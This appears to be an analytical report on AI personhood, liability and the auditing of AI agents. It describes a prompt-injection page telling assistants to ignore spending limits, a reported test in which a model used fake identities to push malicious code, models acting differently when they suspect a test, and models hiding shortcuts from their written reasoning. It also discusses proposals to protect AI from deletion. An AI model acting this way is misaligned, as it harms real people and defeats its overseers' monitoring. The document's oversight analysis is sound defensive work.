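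Trust also matters, because neither side wants to be trading when the other attacks. Suppose each side must choose once between trading and attacking. If the payoff from a lifetime of trade is 6,000, trading is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to trade too. If the payoff is 10,000, about 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein think granting AI systems rights would help by signalling that humans intend to trade.

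Humans also need something to sell. Suppose an AI could service its own computers in an hour, but would lose $1,000 worth of research in that time. Hiring a technician for $300 would still be better, even if the job took ten hours. Salib and Goldstein accept that this trade could end if humans could no longer do anything useful, or if keeping them alive used energy that the AI needed more.

Finally, the AI must be too strong to control easily but too weak to win a war without significant losses. Property could help it become strong enough to win with few losses, because it could buy computing power or weapons. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems no right to improve or copy themselves or to keep their activities private. They would also attach duties to the property rights, such as disclosing how the AI uses its computing power.

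Salib and Goldstein add that rights can hardly make conflict more likely, since conflict is practically certain without them. But that near-certainty follows from the payoffs they chose. If the payoff for a one-sided attack were 2,500 instead of 5,000, both sides could live in peace without new rights, and giving the AI wealth would add a danger for little benefit. They acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to solve.

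None of this depends on whether AI systems can suffer, a question Salib and Goldstein consider too uncertain to be a good basis for legal rights. They suggest that if AI systems have interests, the freedom to choose and pursue their own goals might serve them better than protections designed by humans.

### Agents with nobody behind them

Leibo and colleagues are concerned with a more immediate problem, which is that a person harmed by an AI agent could have nobody to sue. They imagine an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies, and harms somebody years later.

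They would give such an agent only the parts of personhood that solve this problem. It would need a stable identity, perhaps through registration or a cryptographic address, so that a court could find it and seize its operating funds or "arrest" its core software, much as courts arrest ships. The agent would not need a vote, and nobody would have to decide whether it was conscious.

The comparison with ships is weakest on enforcement. A ship can be in only one harbour at a time, while copies of an agent may be running in several countries. Someone who releases a harmful agent anonymously also has no reason to register it. If Alexander and colleagues are right about suits against ships, a legislature could let courts seize an ownerless agent's money without making the agent a person.

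Blycha and colleagues want to prevent ownerless agents from doing business. They propose registering AI systems as legal objects, each tied to at least one identified legal person, and argue that organisations should deal only with registered agents. This would not stop an unregistered agent from breaking into a computer, but it would make it harder for the agent to earn money.

### Persons the law makes and persons it recognises

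Alexander and colleagues warn that arguments for AI personhood often mix up two kinds of legal person. The law creates "fictional" persons, such as companies, but only recognises the personhood that human beings already have. The United Nations calls this recognition "legal identity". It normally begins with birth registration and, under international law, automatically brings basic rights, including the right to life, due process and freedom from slavery.

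Alexander and colleagues think courts may be able to keep treating today's AI systems as objects. They expect more trouble from future companion robots, which people may want to marry, set free or name in their wills.

The choice between the two kinds of personhood would greatly affect human control. A legislature can abolish a fictional person that it created. An AI system with legal identity might be entitled to a hearing before anyone switched it off, and owning it might count as slavery. Salib and Goldstein model their proposal on companies, but it would still prevent a developer from deleting an AI at will, because the AI could sue over its deliberate destruction.

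### A person that cannot pay

The main objection to electronic persons is that they could take on liability and then be unable to pay. This has happened with other artificial persons. In the 1980s a group of governments ran the International Tin Council, which had its own legal personality. When the price of tin collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts, and the English courts refused to make the governments pay them. Courts can sometimes hold the people who control a company liable for its debts, but they rarely do, and an autonomous AI system might have nobody controlling it.

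Suppose a delivery company registers its AI dispatcher as a separate legal person, gives it $100,000 and keeps the profits. The dispatcher's bad instructions then cause a crash that does $5 million of harm. If only the dispatcher is liable, $4.9 million of that harm goes uncompensated.

The arrangement also weakens the company's reason to take care. Suppose the chance of such a crash is 10% a year, and a safeguard costing $200,000 a year would reduce it to 2%. The safeguard prevents an average of $400,000 of harm a year, so it is worth buying. But the company can lose only the dispatcher's $100,000, so its own expected saving is just $8,000. The usual replies are to require more capital or compulsory insurance:

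| What is available to pay claims | Victims receive | Company's yearly saving from the safeguard, before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 of capital | $100,000 | $8,000 |
| $5 million of capital | $5 million | $400,000 |
| $5 million of insurance at a flat price | $5 million | $0 |
| $5 million of insurance priced by risk | $5 million | $400,000 |

With more than $2.5 million of capital, the company would have a reason to buy the safeguard, but only the full $5 million would compensate everyone. That money would have to sit idle, and a single large claim could use it up. Regulators would also have to guess the cost of the worst accident. If they guess too high, small firms cannot afford to use AI, and if they guess too low, victims again go unpaid.

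Compulsory insurance ties up much less money. But it encourages safety only if the insurer can check for safeguards and charge less to companies that have them. This is difficult for a new technology with few past claims. Copies of the same model may also fail in the same way, leaving an insurer with thousands of claims at once.

Insurance doesn't require a new legal person. Car insurance compensates accident victims even though cars aren't legal persons. The European Parliament's 2017 proposal would likewise have required producers or owners to buy insurance. If the law can identify someone to buy the policy, it can usually hold that person or company liable as well.

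Punishing the AI system would not solve the problem, since it cannot go to prison. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI with property has something to lose, so fines could deter it. Fines may deter the systems in their model, which seek resources for their own goals. They are unlikely to deter a dispatcher that has no use for money, and they would not deter even an AI that valued money once a claim had emptied its account.

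### Can software already run a company?

The Lifeboat Foundation's *Your Software Could Have More Rights Than You* argues that, contrary to common belief, software could gain personhood without a new law or court ruling. The best-known argument for this view comes from the American legal scholar Shawn Bayern and relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a type of business whose owners, called members, can write many of its rules themselves. A founder creates an LLC, signs an agreement that commits it to doing whatever a particular program decides, moves money into it, and then resigns as its only member. The LLC is still the legal person, but the program controls everything it does.

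Critics object to the last step because, under a model statute that many states have followed, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 days without a member. Supporters reply that the founder can exclude this rule in the agreement, or set up two LLCs that own each other. A judge might well refuse to read the statute that way, since its drafters wrote it for businesses that people own.

A less ambitious version, in which the founder stays on as a member but lets the program make the decisions, is much easier to defend. The delivery company could probably put its dispatcher in such an LLC with $100,000 today, without any new law. The members would normally not be liable for the LLC's debts, but victims could still sue anyone who was personally careless, such as an engineer who ignored warnings about the dispatcher.

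The bans in Idaho and Utah may not prevent either version, because the legal person would be a company. Ohio's bill comes closer by barring AI systems from leading a business. But a founder could argue that the program holds no position in the company and the members have merely agreed to follow its advice.

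## What oversight and audits does each framing call for?

Whether a person or a program runs a company, anyone investigating a disputed deal has to find out what the program did. The evidence they need depends on whether they treat the program as data, a product or an agent.

### Three disputed orders

Suppose the kitchenware shop's purchasing assistant places three orders in one week, and each leads to a dispute. It orders 300 leaflets about brewing tea and writes the text itself, and a food writer complains that the text copies two pages of her book. It orders 200 cases of mugs instead of 200 mugs, which the owner blames on the software and the vendor blames on a vague instruction. It also buys £7,000 of copper pans despite a £5,000 monthly limit. The owner says nobody approved this, but the vendor suspects someone at the shop raised the limit.

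A data audit examines where the training material came from and what anyone can extract from the weights. The inspector would look for the book in the developer's records, then prompt the model for the two pages with web search switched off, as GEMA's lawyers did with song lyrics. If the model produces the pages, it has memorised them, but the assistant may still have copied the text from a website that morning.

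A product audit examines design files, test results and reports of faults. The inspector could give the assistant the same instruction and supplier's page 100 times. If it orders cases in 30 of those runs, and other customers have complained of the same mistake, the owner has good evidence of a defect. If the vendor doesn't want to hand over the complaints, a court might have to order it to.

An agent audit establishes which assistant acted, what permissions it had, what instructions it received and each action it took. Auditors might find from the log that an employee raised the limit to £8,000 fifteen minutes before the assistant bought the pans, in which case the shop would probably have to pay. Or they might find that the supplier's page contained hidden instructions for visiting AI assistants to ignore spending limits, an attack known as prompt injection. The shop would then have a strong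 argument against the supplier, and perhaps one against the vendor for failing to guard against a well-known attack.

| Disputed fact | Data audit | Product audit | Agent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the leaflet's text come from the weights? | Shows whether the model can reproduce it | Little help | Shows whether the assistant fetched it from a website |
| Does the software tend to confuse cases with single mugs? | No help | Can settle it | Shows only what happened this time |
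| Did anyone at the shop allow the £7,000 order? | No help | Shows whether the limit was designed to hold | Can settle it, if the log is complete |

### Knowing which agent acted

An agent audit can fail at the start if nobody can tell which software acted. If the assistant logs in with the owner's password, the supplier's records will show the owner buying the pans.

Singapore has published the most detailed official advice on this problem. Its technology regulator, IMDA, launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May. The framework recommends that every agent have its own identity, which other software can verify cryptographically. The organisation should tie that identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and keep a central list of its agents so that it can find and remove those it no longer needs. It should also record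 whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

Under the framework, an agent's permissions should normally expire with the task or session, and the agent should not be able to pass them on. Users should not be able to give an agent more power than they have, so an employee who may spend £500 could not authorise an agent to spend £7,000. The framework also recommends limits that software enforces, such as a block on large payments, over limits written into the agent's instructions.

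IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously watch every agent. It recommends that a human approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends regular checks on the approvers, such as how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Response times matter because someone who approves each request within two seconds is probably not reading it.

One of its case studies describes Dayos, a software company whose agent handles internal IT requests. The agent deals with about 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so the case study illustrates the method but not how well it works.

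American standards work is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) asked for advice on behalf of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including on how to make an agent's logs tamper-proof and how to trace its actions back to a human's authorisation. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. The project's official page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is still inviting comments, so auditors have no finished standard to apply.

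The project also starts with agents inside a business's own systems and leaves out agents that arrive from untrusted sources. That would help the shop keep track of its assistant, but it would not help a supplier identify whose assistant was placing an order.

Academics had proposed similar measures earlier. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Chan and colleagues, one of the 21 articles that Raji and Bashir reviewed, considers identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a record that links the source data to the agent's decision, the action and its effect, and that logs each time one agent hands work to another. Such a record could connect the two pages of the food writer's book to the website where the assistant found them.

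### A register and credentials that expire

The register of AI systems that Blycha and colleagues want is part of the "Autonomy Under Law Architecture", a larger design from November 2026 that is meant to work between organisations. When the shop's registered assistant placed an order, it would present a digital credential, and the supplier's software would check that the credential was valid and covered the purchase. Before each important action, separate software would compare the action with the shop's rules and allow it, deny it, refer it to a person or forward it to a central system for a decision.

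If the assistant passed part of its work to another agent, that agent's credential could only be narrower than the assistant's, and revoking the assistant's credential would cancel both. Some suppliers might not hear of the revocation at once, but they would stop accepting the credential when it expired. A revoked assistant could keep ordering from such a supplier for an hour at most if its credential lasts an hour, but possibly for most of a month if it lasts 30 days.

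Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the design could not control a copy running on hardware outside the scheme, except where other businesses refuse to deal with that copy. They leave it to future simulations to test how well the design works, and at what cost.

### What developers must report

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

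The agent framing closely fits one kind of reportable incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring and materially increases catastrophic risk by doing so. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. A developer can discover such an incident only by monitoring what the model does.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. Neither law would help with the copper pans. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. SB 53 also does not require an independent audit, so the public depends heavily on what developers choose to investigate.

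### Companies that manage models like staff

Some companies are adopting rules for models that resemble rules for employees. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Under that standard, an assistant that could not buy the pans within its budget should have stopped and told the owner.

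Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. For now, auditors can measure conduct against the code, but it provides no evidence that models will follow it.

The Next Web reports in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* that in October Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, compared advanced models to powerful insiders who might make mistakes or be compromised. He wanted an authorised person always to be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.

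Comparing AI models to employees is useful because companies already limit what trusted employees can do alone. A bank may require two signatures for a large transfer even if it has no reason to doubt either person. But a dishonest purchasing employee affects one shop, while a flaw in a purchasing model could affect thousands of shops on the same day. Auditors also need to look for patterns across customers, which usually only the vendor or the developer can see.

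### Why behaviour is harder to audit than a file

Unlike a file, which stays the same between inspections, an agent can behave differently each time it runs. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. At that rate, an inspector who ran the exercise five times would have about a 31% chance of seeing no such actions.

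In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The institute then replayed the situation in a simulation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

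An auditor therefore cannot rely on interviewing the model. The shop's assistant might correctly explain that it must not spend more than £5,000 and then spend £7,000.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their output more often stated that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, test results may understate how often the models attack in ordinary use. Suppose an agent breaks its rules in 10% of runs when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 80% of an inspector's runs, the inspector will measure a rate of 2%, while customers may experience 10%.

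Suspicion of a test can also have the opposite effect, because a model that believes its victims are simulated may treat attacking them as acceptable. A developer could then dismiss a bad result by arguing that the model had recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem anyway. This seems right, since Mythos 5 also attacked real people after reasoning that they were not real.

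More realistic tests should help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test set-up whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real use. But later models may get better at telling them apart. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is still necessary, but that control should depend mainly on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. For example, the shop could start its assistant with a £100 limit and raise it only after checking a month of orders.

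### Can auditors trust written reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but an auditor who looks there for the motive for an order can be misled. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally exposed the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts the model admitted would have overestimated the improvement.

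Models can leave out other relevant thoughts. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic examined the internal workings of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and found signs that in about 29% of transcripts the model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping because it may reveal a plan to evade a spending limit, for example, though the absence of such a plan proves little. The record of actions is more reliable if the surrounding software creates it and the model cannot edit it. That software can record that the assistant opened a web page and then submitted an order, whatever the model's stated reason.

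This distinction should affect how courts use logs. If a company loses cases because its agent wrote down a suspicion or a dishonest plan, the agent's developer has a reason to train models not to write such things in their reasoning. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and cites the accident as an example of why. A court could reduce this incentive by giving more weight to the agent's actions and to how the company supervised it.

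### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Reading logs takes a lot of time. After its incident, the UK institute scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts containing nearly four million messages, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports. At ten seconds a message, one person would need more than five working years to read them.

Software can do most of the reading and pass suspicious cases to people. It may make mistakes, especially if it uses the same model as the agent, because language models tend to rate their own output favourably. Blycha and colleagues therefore suggest that a business could require a different model for monitoring. A business can also reduce costs by focusing on actions that would be expensive or hard to undo. A small shop might examine every payment above £1,000 and ignore most price searches.

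Privacy is a harder objection, because a complete log of the shop's assistant might include customers' addresses and messages between staff. Keeping the log for years would help settle old disputes, but a thief or a curious employee could read it. The shop could delete the text of conversations sooner than records of payments and permission changes, although it would lose some evidence.

Another risk of a public register is that competitors could use it to find out who runs which agents. Blycha and colleagues would leave names, prices and contract terms out of the public record. It would show only that an agent is registered to an identified person or company and that nobody has revoked it. The registrar would know the person or company's name and disclose it when the law required. This would protect businesses from their competitors, but they would have to trust the registrar with a valuable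 list of who runs which agents.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. A vendor may regard its standing instructions as valuable, and a developer that published all its safety tests might make it easier to train models to pass them. Confidential inspection addresses much of this concern. For example, Anthropic made an extendable eight-week agreement with the outside evaluator METR in connection with Anthropic's hacking incidents. But a company that chooses its own inspector and sets the terms can limit what the inspector sees, so a regulator or court may need the power to appoint one.

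The strength of the trade-secret objection also depends on what the audit examines. An inspector can find out who allowed the £7,000 order without seeing the weights or the training data. Most of the relevant records concern the shop's own business, but the vendor may hold them on its servers, so the shop should secure a right to them in its contract with the vendor before any dispute arises.
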